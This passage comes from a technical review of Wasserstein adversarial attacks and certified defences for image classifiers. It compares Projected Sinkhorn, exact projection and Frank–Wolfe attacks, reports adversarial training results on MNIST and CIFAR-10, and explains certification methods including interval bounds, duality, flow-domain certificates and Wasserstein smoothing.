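The published code suggests that the paper's scale for CIFAR-10 multiplies the radius by 3,072, the number of values in a picture if each channel counts separately, rather than by 1,024, the number of pixel positions. *attack_cifar_baseline.py*, the script that runs the CIFAR-10 attack, by default raises the radius by 0.001 at each of 400 steps and stops at 0.4. The reported results go up to a scale value of 1,000, which would be a radius of 0.33 with 3,072 values but 0.98 with 1,024. Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) also print a sample of the attack's output in *improved_wasserstein*, the guide to the code, with accuracy of 59.8% at a radius of 0.005. With 3,072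 values, this radius is about 15 on the paper's scale, and the paper reports 68% at 10 and 58% at 20. With 1,024, it would be about 5, where the paper reports 76%. The sample doesn't name the network, but its schedule matches the CIFAR-10 script.

Hu and colleagues' formula also normalises each channel separately and adds up the distances, which triples the total when the three channels hold equal mass. For such an image, a value of 100 means a radius of about 0.011 on Wong and colleagues' scale. A rough check using the original attack supports this conversion, which the table uses. When Hu and colleagues reran that attack, it left 77% accuracy at a value of 1,000, which converts to 0.11, and Wong and colleagues had reported 76% at 0.1. If the code instead normalises the three channels together, the CIFAR-10 radii are three times as large as those shown.

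| Value on Hu and colleagues' scale | MNIST radius | MNIST, original attack | MNIST, new attack | CIFAR-10 radius | CIFAR-10, original attack | CIFAR-10, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 100% | 90% | 0.001 | 82% | 68% |
| 50 | 0.064 | 100% | 68% | 0.005 | 82% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 94% | 39% | 0.011 | 82% | 20% |
| 200 | 0.26 | 91% | 8% | 0.022 | 81% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 83% | 1% | 0.054 | 80% | 1% |
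| 1,000 | 1.28 | 71% | 1% | 0.11 | 77% | 0% |

The first MNIST figures are higher than the network's clean accuracy of about 97%, which Hu and colleagues don't explain, so small differences in that column mean little, but the large differences are clear. At a radius of 0.1, the new attack reduces the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to at most 1%, or to less than 10% if the radii need to be tripled. Nearly all of the original 76% accuracy was due to the weakness of the original attack.

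### Why projected Sinkhorn stops short

Hu and colleagues kept the entropic projection and changed the step before it. Wu and colleagues examined the projection itself, using a problem small enough to solve precisely. They drew two random 20×20-pixel images, a and b, and scaled each to a mass of 1. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.797. They then projected b onto balls around a and measured how far the result was from a.

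For a ball of radius 0.5, the correct projection lies on the boundary, at a distance of 0.5, but Projected Sinkhorn returned an image at 0.267. When Wu and colleagues gave the entropy term less weight, the distance rose to 0.402 and then to 0.437, while the number of rounds needed rose from 28 to 205. When they increased λ to 20,000 to reduce the weight further, the computation failed numerically.

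The test with a radius of 1 is more revealing because b already lies inside the ball, at a distance of 0.797 from the centre, so a correct projection would not move it. Projected Sinkhorn moved it inwards, to between 0.356 and 0.555.

This happens because the entropy term in the objective outweighs the squared error. In a uniform image of 400 pixels, each pixel holds 0.0025 of the mass, so getting every pixel wrong by 10% adds only about 0.00001 to the squared error. Moving half of each pixel's mass to a neighbour lowers the entropy term by (log 2)/λ, which is about 0.0007 when λ is 1,000. This reduction is more than 50 times the added error, so the best solution is close to a blurred copy of the original image, regardless of the gradient step.

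This badly weakens PGD, which depends on many small steps adding up. If each projection pulls the image back towards the centre of the ball, the next step starts from there and the attack makes little progress. Wu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PGD with projected Sinkhorn barely reduced accuracy at step sizes of 0.01 or less and needed steps of 0.1 or 1 to make progress. This is probably also why larger steps helped Hu and colleagues so much.

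### Projecting the transport plan exactly

Wu and colleagues avoided the difficulty by running the attack on transport plans instead of images. The adversarial image is the column sums of the plan, Πᵀ1, so the loss is a function of Π and the attacker can compute its gradient in the usual way. A gradient step adds the same amount to every entry in column j, in proportion to how fast the loss rises when pixel j gets brighter. If G is the plan after this step, the projection is

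minimise ½‖Π − G‖² over Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ ε.

The original projection also linked all the rows by requiring the plan's column sums to match a separate image z. Here only the budget links them. Wu and colleagues replace the budget with a penalty of τ per unit of transport cost, so each row can be solved separately. The algorithm subtracts τCᵢⱼ from each entry of row i, then subtracts a constant from every entry in the row and sets any negative entries to zero. Sorting the entries lets it find the exact constant that makes the row sum to xᵢ.

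The only remaining unknown is the Lagrange multiplier on the transport cost, which bisection can find easily. If the plan's transport cost exceeds ε, the multiplier is too low. If the cost is below ε, the multiplier is too high, unless it is already zero. Bisection starts from an interval that must contain the answer, tests the midpoint and keeps the correct half. In the experiments, about 15 rounds located the multiplier to within 0.0001.

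In this example, the image is the two-pixel (0.6, 0.4) from the previous section, the gradient step adds 0.3 to both entries in the second column, and the budget is 0.1. For any τ below 0.3, the first row of the projected plan moves (0.3 − τ)/2 to the right, and the second row moves nothing back. Wu and colleagues' formula gives a starting interval of 0 to 2. Bisection first tries τ = 1 and 0.5, which move nothing, then 0.25, which moves 0.025, and 0.125, which moves 0.0875. The next value, 0.0625, moves 0.119 and exceeds the budget, so the answer lies between these last two values. The search converges to τ = 0.1, which moves exactly 0.1 and gives the image (0.5, 0.5) on the edge of the ball. Projected Sinkhorn with λ = 1 stopped at (0.543, 0.457).

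The method finds the nearest permitted plan exactly. This plan doesn't always give the nearest permitted image, but every image in the ball has a permitted plan, so searching among plans doesn't exclude any of those images. To save memory, though, Wu and colleagues keep the 5×5 windows of the original attack.

### An attack that needs no projection

Their second attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which never leaves the ball and so never has to project. At each step the attacker treats the loss as if it were linear, with the slope it has at the current plan, and finds the permitted plan Π̂ that would raise this linear loss most. The routine that finds Π̂ is called a linear minimisation oracle, because it minimises the negative of the slope. The attacker then moves part of the way towards Π̂:

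Π ← (1 − η)Π + ηΠ̂, with η = 2/(t + 1) at step t.

An average of two permitted plans is itself permitted, so the new plan still satisfies the row sums and the budget.

A Lagrange multiplier τ on the transport budget helps here too. For a given τ, pixel i should send all of its mass to the destination j with the lowest Hᵢⱼ + τCᵢⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the negative of the slope. But knowing the correct τ is not enough to recover the plan. Wu and colleagues give the example of one pixel that holds all the mass and has an empty neighbour, with a budget of 0.5. The optimal plan moves half of the mass to the neighbour. At the correct τ, staying and moving are equally good, so τ doesn't determine how much to send. A tiny rounding error can move all of the mass, at a transport cost of 1, twice the budget.

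A small entropy term of weight γ = 0.001 resolves these ties. The mass of pixel i is then split among destinations j in proportion to exp(−(Hᵢⱼ + τCᵢⱼ)/γ), and bisection finds τ as before. Entropy does much less harm here than in projected Sinkhorn because the problem is now linear, and earlier theory shows that the error in an entropy-regularised linear program shrinks exponentially as γ falls. A small γ also doesn't slow the search for τ.

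Wu and colleagues let pixels become brighter than white during the search, then repaired the transport plan at the end with a second, slower projection. The repair matters most on MNIST, where many pixels are already white. In a batch of 100 digits attacked at a radius of 0.5, the brightest pixel reached 4.1 times white before the repair, and in the worst image 16% of the mass lay above white. On the standard MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, the repair raised adversarial accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4%. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to repair images from the older attack, projected Sinkhorn, so they left them unrepaired, which gave that attack an unfair advantage.

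The older attack, projected Sinkhorn, was still far weaker than exact projection. In that batch of 100 digits, its images lay at an average distance of 0.11 from the originals, although the limit was 0.5. Images from exact projection lay at an average of 0.44, even after the repair. On the standard CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.005, accuracy fell to 3.4% under exact projection and 3.7% under Frank–Wolfe, but only to 65.6% under the best-tuned version of projected Sinkhorn. Exact projection reduced accuracy to 30.3% even at a radius of 0.001. Wu and colleagues also attacked a 50-layer network that classified 72% of 100 ImageNet photographs correctly. At a radius of 0.005, its accuracy fell to 7% under exact projection and 38.1% under projected Sinkhorn.

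### The trained networks under the exact attack

Wu and colleagues ran the same attacks on two networks they trained themselves and on the adversarially trained networks that Wong and colleagues had released. In the table below, the original attack is projected Sinkhorn with Wong and colleagues' entropy setting, and the exact attack is PGD with exact projection, including the repair. The smaller radius is 0.1 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10, and the larger is 0.5 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

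| Network | Clean | Smaller radius, original attack | Smaller radius, exact attack | Larger radius, original attack | Larger radius, exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.9% | 96.5% | 63.4% | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, trained by Wong and colleagues | 97.3% | 95.0% | 1.1% | 86.5% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, trained by Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 94.9% | 92.6% | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.8% | 93.0% | 30.3% | 85.7% | 3.4% |
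| CIFAR-10, trained by Wong and colleagues | 81.7% | 81.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Wu and colleagues | 82.6% | 82.4% | 76.8% | 81.8% | 56.8% |

On MNIST, adversarial training with projected Sinkhorn made the network less robust than ordinary training did. At a radius of 0.1, the standard network kept 63.4% accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 1.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second network had overfitted to the attack it was trained on.

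This explanation is plausible because exact projection tends to concentrate the change on a few pixels, while projected Sinkhorn spreads it widely. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the picture, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the entropy term. They argue that the term makes every pixel share its mass with its neighbours, and that these flows cancel in areas of even brightness, leaving a visible change only at edges. They reproduced the effect by raising the entropy weight in their own Frank–Wolfe attack. Training on such diffuse changes may never expose a network to concentrated ones.

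Hu and colleagues' results on MNIST are less extreme but support a similar conclusion. The average radius at which an attack succeeds equals the area under the curve of accuracy against radius. For the adversarially trained network, their figures give an area of roughly 0.14, about the same as the 0.135 they measured for the standard network. The training therefore brought no clear benefit under their attack, whereas it did harm under exact projection. At a radius of 0.1, their attack would leave the trained network with an accuracy between 39% and 68%, far above the 1.1% that Wu and colleagues found, so it missed many inputs that a stronger attack can break.

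On CIFAR-10, by contrast, training with the weak attack did make the network more robust, but at a radius of 0.005, a twentieth of the one for which Wong and colleagues reported 76% accuracy. At the smaller radius, their trained network kept 42.2% accuracy against exact projection and 41.2% against Frank–Wolfe, while the standard network kept less than 4%. Hu and colleagues' attack left the trained network with 35% at almost the same radius, if the conversion is right, so two quite different attacks gave roughly similar results.

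It isn't clear why the outcome differs so much between MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST's black background may be part of the reason. Concentrating mass on a few pixels changes a digit in a way that projected Sinkhorn rarely does. CIFAR-10 images have mass everywhere, so training covers a wider range of changes. Neither group tested this explanation.

### Training again with the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues trained their own networks with Frank–Wolfe, the faster of their two attacks, at a fixed radius. On MNIST they used 40 steps per image and a radius of 0.3. This network kept 80.2% accuracy at that radius and 59.7% at 0.5, where the network from Wong and colleagues kept 0.6%. Training collapsed at radii of 0.4 and 0.5.

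On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.005, with at most 30 steps per image. The new network's lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks at that radius was 56.8%, compared with 41.2% for the earlier network. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher, so training with the better attack improved robustness without making the network less accurate on ordinary images. The comparison favours the new network in one respect, because Wu and colleagues trained it at exactly the radius they tested, while Wong and colleagues trained the earlier network with nominal radii from 0.01 to 0.38.

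These scores are more trustworthy than the original 76% because the strongest test attack was not the one used in training. There is still some sign of overfitting to the training attack, Frank–Wolfe. At a radius of 0.5, the retrained MNIST network's accuracy was 66.8% under Frank–Wolfe but 59.7% under exact projection.

The white limit also makes the MNIST figure less reliable. Without the repair, exact projection reduced the same network's accuracy to 44.6%. The images behind that number are not valid, but an attack that respected the limit throughout its search might find valid ones that are missed when the repair comes afterwards. The repair can badly weaken an attack, as Wu and colleagues found when they used Frank–Wolfe against Wong and colleagues' MNIST network. With the repair, accuracy rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5, although a larger radius can only help an attacker.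 Without it, accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

Hu and colleagues trained with their own attack and let the radius grow from 0.1 to 10. Their MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 92.8%, about four points below that of Wong and colleagues' network. At a radius of 0.13 it kept 81% accuracy against Hu and colleagues' attack, compared with 39% for the earlier network, and at 0.26 it kept 67% compared with 8%. Its accuracy then fell steadily, to 1% at a radius of about 2.

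On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 84.4%. At a radius of about 0.011, the retrained network kept 52% accuracy, compared with 20% for the earlier one. Its accuracy was 43% at twice that radius and stayed there as the radius grew another eightfold. Hu and colleagues don't comment on this plateau. A larger budget should help the attacker, so the plateau probably reflects a problem with the attack, such as gradients that no longer give it a useful direction, and the 43% is weak evidence of true robustness.

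Hu and colleagues' networks did slightly worse than Wong and colleagues' at large radii against the original, weaker attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that the earlier networks may have overfitted to that attack, since they were trained on it. The other possibility is that resisting a stronger attack takes a larger network. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this by doubling the width of the layers in *Improved Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, a workshop version of the same work. The gap barely narrowed, which counts against the second explanation. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues attacked the other group's retrained networks, so their accuracies can't show which training method is better.

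### Shifts, rotations and blur

If the Wasserstein distance suits everyday image changes as well as its advocates hope, a network trained against Wasserstein perturbations should cope better with shifts, rotations and blur. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing a standard network with their own retrained one on test images altered by fixed amounts of each, with no attacker choosing the worst case.

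| Change to the image | MNIST, standard | MNIST, retrained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift by 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift by 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 5° | 98.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation by 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
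| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Hu and colleagues count blur on CIFAR-10 as the only case where the training helped, but their figures also show a gain of 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by 20°. At 10° the retrained network is less accurate than the standard one, but only because its clean accuracy is lower. It keeps 96% of its correct classifications, compared with 91% for the standard network. On MNIST the retrained network does worse in almost every test, and its one-point gain at the largest shift is too small to mean much.

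The training attack probably explains the improvement on blurred pictures. Hu and colleagues kept the entropy term in their projection, which spreads each pixel's mass over its neighbours, much as a blur does. Their network may have learned to classify blurred pictures by training on many slightly blurred ones. Shifts on CIFAR-10 left little room for improvement because they hardly reduced the standard network's accuracy. Training on this dataset usually includes random crops that move the picture by up to four pixels, and the attack script contains the same setting.

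One explanation Hu and colleagues offer for the poor results is that adversarial training protects only within a small radius, while natural changes are large. On MNIST, the average Wasserstein distance is 0.5 for a 5° rotation and 4.2 for a 20% shift. Their retrained network resists their attack on 41% of digits at a radius of 0.5, and on almost none at 2. They expect defences that hold at a larger radius to protect against natural changes too.

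But that can't be the whole explanation. The mildest blur moves a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.8 on their scale, or about 0.27 on Wong and colleagues' scale. That is more than twenty times the radius at which the retrained network's accuracy under attack drops to 52%, yet the network classifies 69.5% of the blurred pictures correctly. A network can classify naturally changed pictures correctly without being robust at that radius, because a natural change is a single point in the ball rather than the worst point. A small radius of protection also doesn't explain why, on MNIST, the retrained network loses more accuracy than the standard one to rotations and to the two milder blurs.

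Their other explanation is that the Wasserstein ball contains too many kinds of perturbation. Shifts and rotations move neighbouring pixels in nearly the same direction, while an attacker inside the ball can move each bit of mass in a different direction. Training a network against all of these movements wastes effort on changes that never occur in practice. Hu and colleagues note that if the defender knows which changes to expect, simply adding shifted and rotated copies to the training images works well.

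For a defender who doesn't know, they suggest restricting the ball to smooth movements. One way would be to limit the variance of the transport plan, meaning how much the movements differ in direction and length. A uniform shift would then have zero variance, however far it went. But this constraint isn't convex, so it doesn't fit into the existing projection. A simpler option is to filter the fine detail out of the gradient before each step. Local transport plans would still limit both approaches, because shifting an MNIST digit by 10% means moving it 2.8 pixels, and a 5×5 window allows only two.

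## Why do the usual certified defences give no guarantee here?

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness even in an ordinary ℓ∞ ball. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts failed to make the network misclassify, although an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network read it as a 2. By 2019 researchers could rule out such cases for modest networks by proving robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. Wong and colleagues tried to extend these proofs to Wasserstein balls, found that one part transferred, and concluded that the rest would need "fundamentally new techniques". Their reason is sound for some certificates but not all.

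### Intervals from pixels to scores

Exact solvers can check every image in a ball, but in the worst case they search through a huge number of combinations. Most certificates therefore replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the larger set may include activations that no real input produces, but it must never leave out a real one. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.

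Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel, which are xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε for an ℓ∞ ball. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns an interval with midpoint μ and half-width r into one with midpoint Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is applied to both ends of the interval. At the output, the method subtracts the highest possible score of each wrong label from the lowest possible score of the correct one. If every difference is positive, no image in the ball can change the label.

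Take two pixels with brightness (x₁, x₂) = (0.6, 0.4), each of which can change by up to ε = 0.05. Suppose the score for the correct label is x₁ + x₂ and the score for the other label is x₁ − x₂. The first lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so bounding each score separately proves a margin of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The true margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.7. The proven margin is smaller because it combines a low x₁ in the first score with a high x₁ in the second, although x₁ must have the same value in both.

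The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues also found that training a network against these bounds makes them much tighter. On MNIST, they trained a network with a proven error rate of at most 2.23% for ε = 0.1, using an exact solver for the final check.

### The duality certificate

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep more of the dependence between units. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, they replace its graph with the triangle that encloses it. If the input can lie between −1 and 1, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5 at input 0, where the real output is 0. Finding the smallest margin between two labels then becomes a linear program.

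Solving that program for every image and every wrong label would take too long, so Wong and Kolter use its dual. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and they compute such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, much like the pass that computes gradients. The final output of this pass is a vector v with one entry per pixel.

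Only one term in this final bound depends on the attacker's ball, the largest value of vᵀz over images z in the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, this maximum is vᵀx + ε‖v‖₁, since the attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction of v's sign. Other ℓp balls need a different norm of v. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, extended the method to residual networks and noted that it could handle other kinds of constraint.

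### The conjugate Sinkhorn iteration

For a Wasserstein ball, the term becomes

maximise vᵀz over z and Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x, Πᵀ1 = z and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ ε.

The constraints are the same as in the PGD projection, but the objective is linear instead of squared. Wong and colleagues add the same entropy term as before and derive a simpler algorithm, the conjugate Sinkhorn iteration. The linear objective fixes the multiplier βⱼ at λvⱼ, which removes the β update and its Lambert W function and leaves only the α and ψ updates.

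The entropy term does less harm here than in an attack. The sum of Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ can't be positive when the entries of the plan total 1, so the regularised dual never underestimates what the attacker can achieve, though it may overestimate it. For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) with a budget of 0.1, the most mass the attacker can put in the second pixel is 0.5. The regularised dual gives 0.594 with λ = 10 and 0.501 with λ = 1,000. Any values of α and ψ ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop early.

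Limiting transport to 5×5 windows only weakens an attack, but a proof with the same limit covers just part of the Wasserstein ball, because it leaves out perturbations that move pixel mass farther.

### One pixel costs almost nothing

The duality bound also needs a range for the input of every ReLU, because the triangle depends on that range. Wong and colleagues argue that existing defences get these ranges by passing pixel intervals through the network, and that a Wasserstein ball makes the pixel intervals useless.

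An MNIST digit has a total brightness of roughly 100 if white counts as 1, so one white pixel holds about 1% of the mass. Emptying that pixel into its neighbours changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.01. Filling a black pixel at the edge of a stroke changes it by the same amount, and filling one ten pixels from the nearest ink changes it by about 0.1. A radius of 0.01 therefore lets any single pixel on or beside a stroke take any value from black to white, and a radius of 0.1 does the same for most background pixels. If no pixel may exceed white, emptying the middle of a thick stroke requires a slightly larger radius because the ink has to travel further.

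Each of these changes uses up the attacker's whole budget of 0.01, but the intervals allow all of them at once. Emptying a hundred white pixels would use at least 1.0, a hundred times the budget, and the intervals don't require the removed ink to move to other pixels. They therefore allow a completely black image, whichever digit the original image shows. The network gives that image only one label, so a proof from pixel intervals could succeed for at most one of the ten digits.

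The problem is worse for colour pictures. In a uniform grey picture at half brightness, the 3,072 colour values add up to 1,536, and emptying or filling one of them takes a Wasserstein distance of 0.5/1,536, or about 0.0003. At a radius of 0.001, the smallest that Wu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the intervals therefore already allow every possible picture, and a successful proof would show that the network gives them all the same label.

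Pixel intervals describe a Wasserstein ball only loosely, and this looseness is present before the first layer. Tighter bounds in later layers can't remove it, and neither can the training that helped Gowal and colleagues. An ℓ∞ ball avoids the problem because pixel intervals describe it exactly.

### Ranges without pixel intervals

The argument is decisive against interval bound propagation, but it doesn't apply to Wong and Kolter's own algorithm, which finds the range of a first-layer unit with weights w by maximising and minimising wᵀz over the ball directly. For an ℓ∞ ball, this gives the same range as pixel intervals, so the distinction is easy to miss, but for a Wasserstein ball the two ranges differ greatly.

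Moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j changes wᵀz by wⱼ − wᵢ and costs Cᵢⱼ. For any image z within radius ε of x, it follows that

|wᵀz − wᵀx| ≤ ε · max over i ≠ j of |wⱼ − wᵢ| / Cᵢⱼ.

The maximum is the steepest slope in the unit's weights when they are viewed as a picture. This inequality is one half of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the duality's more common use, measuring the distance between two whole distributions of data.

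Suppose a unit subtracts the total brightness of a digit's right half from that of its left half, and each half totals 50, so the unit's value is 0. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can move one white pixel's worth of brightness across the middle, which changes the value by 2. The slope formula also gives a limit of 2. But pixel intervals allow the attacker to erase either half, so they give a range of at least −50 to 50.

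Certifiers can handle deeper layers in a similar way. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) divides the common methods for finding these ranges into interval propagation and backsubstitution, which traces linear bounds on a unit back through the earlier layers. At the input, backsubstitution needs only the maximum of a linear function over the ball, which the conjugate Sinkhorn iteration bounds.

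The Sinkhorn approach takes more computation because it requires an iterative calculation for each bound, whereas an ℓ∞ ball requires only one norm. The smallest CIFAR-10 network in Gowal and colleagues' experiments has 8,300 hidden units, so finding an upper and a lower limit for each could take 16,600 runs per picture. The slope formula takes less computation but doesn't account for where the pixel intensity is in the picture, so it may give wider ranges.

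The obstacle was real for one family of methods, but it was less fundamental than Wong and colleagues thought. They expected it to arise for ℓ1 attacks too, which can also concentrate their budget on one pixel. But Wong and Kolter's formula already covered ℓ1 balls, and *Provable Robustness against All Adversarial ℓp-Perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports networks with nontrivial proofs for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together.

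### What an ℓp proof is worth in Wasserstein distance

An existing ℓp certificate does cover a very small Wasserstein ball. If the Wasserstein distance is ε, the ℓ1 change is at most 2ε, the ℓ2 change is at most √2 ε, and no pixel's share of the mass changes by more than ε. The table converts three illustrative certificates for a digit with a total brightness of 100.

| Norm | Certified change in brightness | Wasserstein radius covered |
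|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.0035 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.005 |

The first row matches the ℓ∞-certified MNIST network that Wong and colleagues attacked at a radius of 1.0, a thousand times the radius its proof covers. On the half-grey picture, the proof for their certified CIFAR-10 network covers a Wasserstein radius of about 0.000005, so it doesn't guarantee the network's 61% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, which was only measured in tests.

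Some of that resistance may still be real. Training against the ℓ∞ certificate favours a small ‖v‖₁, and no two entries of v can differ by more than ‖v‖₁. The training therefore also limits the slopes that a Wasserstein attacker exploits, although the limit is too loose to prove much.

The ℓ2 row applies to Lipschitz networks, which limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. According to *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), no ℓ2 change of size ε can alter the label of a network with Lipschitz constant l if the gap between the top two scores is larger than √2·l·ε. With l = 1 and a gap of 0.71, the ℓ2 radius is 0.5. These networks also help estimate Wasserstein distances between collections of images, but this gives no certificate for a Wasserstein ball around a single image.

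### Certificates built for other kinds of movement

General verifiers could in principle handle a Wasserstein ball. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated linear bounds for almost any network and allowed attacks outside the ℓp family. In their example, an attacker swaps words for synonyms, and dynamic programming finds the worst value of the linear bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes this kind of analysis as the basis of state-of-the-art verification. For ℓp balls, the paper uses Hölder's inequality, the general form of the norm formula above. A Wasserstein version would replace that last step with the slope formula or the conjugate Sinkhorn iteration.

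*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) certifies networks against smooth distortions, in which every pixel moves a limited distance and neighbouring pixels move in similar ways. This restriction resembles the smoothness limit that Hu and colleagues proposed in the same year. But the certificate has no equivalent Wasserstein radius, because it limits how far each pixel moves regardless of how much mass moves, whereas a Wasserstein attacker can move a tiny amount of mass a long way.

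### A direct certificate in the flow domain

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) seems to give the only published certificate for Wasserstein balls that doesn't use smoothing. It uses a change of variables from Levine and Feizi, which describes a change to an image by the net flow of mass between each pair of adjacent pixels. When distance is measured along rows and columns, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total flow that produces the change. Wegel and colleagues use the flows as the network's input, which turns the Wasserstein problem into an ℓ1 problem.

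This needs no new kind of network. Flows change pixels linearly, so the first layer can include the conversion from flows to pixels. The new weight on a flow is the difference between the weights of the two pixels it connects, which is the slope from the earlier formula. In the two-pixel example, a flow δ to the right gives (0.6 − δ, 0.4 + δ). The two scores become 1 and 0.2 − 2δ, so within a radius of 0.1 the margin is at least 0.6, the true minimum. Pixel intervals would prove only 0.4, because they allow the total to change, while flows preserve it.

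An MNIST digit has 1,512 flows, and most combinations of them would make some pixel negative. The basic method certifies against these impossible images too. A refined version excludes them but has to solve a harder optimisation problem. With an exact solver, it would find the true robust radius. On one example with a linear classifier, excluding the impossible images made the certified radius about 1.6 times larger. Each flow also needs a starting image, and the best choice varies from digit to digit, so Wegel and colleagues try several and keep the largest certificate.

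Wegel and colleagues tested the method on 100 MNIST digits, using a three-layer network and FROWN, a verifier designed to tighten linear bounds by optimisation (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019, *Fastened CROWN*). The certificates were about four times as strong as those for one of Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifiers, whose base classifier was similarly accurate at about 98%. The advantage may be smaller, because Levine and Feizi divide their radii by √2 to match straight-line distance, and Wegel and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. If they didn't, the factor falls to about 2.8.

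The result shows that useful Wasserstein certificates don't require smoothing, at least for a small network. FROWN scales very badly with depth, so Wegel and colleagues don't claim that their guarantees are better in general. A smoothing guarantee doesn't depend on the network's depth.

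## How does Wasserstein smoothing prove robustness?

Wasserstein smoothing is randomized smoothing that adds noise to the flows of mass between neighbouring pixels instead of to the pixels. This let Levine and Feizi reuse an existing proof of robustness to ℓ1 perturbations, but the certified radii are small.

### From images to flows

Take an image x with n rows and m columns and a total mass of 1. A flow plan δ gives one number for each border between two adjacent pixels: the net mass that crosses it, with a minus sign for movement to the left or upwards. Applying the plan gives a new image, written Δ(x, δ), in which each pixel has gained what flowed in and lost what flowed out. There are (n−1)m + n(m−1) borders. Applying two plans in turn has the same effect as applying their sum:

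Δ(Δ(x, δ), δ′) = Δ(x, δ + δ′).

Levine and Feizi's lemma states that, when distance runs along rows and columns,

W(x, x′) = min of ‖δ‖₁ over all plans δ with Δ(x, δ) = x′.

In the row of four pixels from the first section, moving 0.1 of mass from the first pixel to the last turns (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) into (0.4, 0.5, 0, 0.1). The mass crosses all three borders, so the flow plan is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its ℓ1 norm is 0.3, which is the Wasserstein distance. Moving 0.1 from the second pixel to the third crosses only the middle border, so the plan is (0, 0.1, 0) and the norm is 0.1.

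The lemma holds because any movement of mass can be split into single-pixel steps. Mass that moves three columns and two rows crosses five pixel borders, and its transport cost is also five per unit. The minimum total flow is therefore no more than the minimum transport cost. It can't be less either, since each unit of flow moves one unit of mass by one pixel. Ling and Okada proved this equivalence in 2007 to compute the distance faster. They counted the flow in each direction across a border separately, and Levine and Feizi halved the number of variables by keeping only the difference.

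The lemma takes a minimum over flow plans because a grid allows many plans between the same two images, whereas a single row allows only one. In a 2×2 image, mass can move from the top left to the bottom right through either of the other two pixels. A flow of 0.05 around all four pixels leaves the image unchanged, although its ℓ1 norm is 0.2.

### The proof

To classify an image, the defender draws an independent random number for every border, applies these numbers as a flow plan, and has the base classifier label the result. The defender repeats this many times and outputs the most frequent label. The random numbers follow a Laplace distribution, whose density at t is proportional to exp(−|t|/b), where the scale b is σ/√2 and σ is the standard deviation.

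If an attacker changes x into an image x̃ at a distance of at most ρ, then by the lemma some plan δ* with ‖δ*‖₁ ≤ ρ turns x into x̃. Since plans add, a noisy copy of x̃ is Δ(x, δ* + noise), so the attacker has only shifted the centre of the noise by δ*. Levine and Feizi write this out by describing every image as a flow from one fixed reference image, which makes the base classifier a function of flows.

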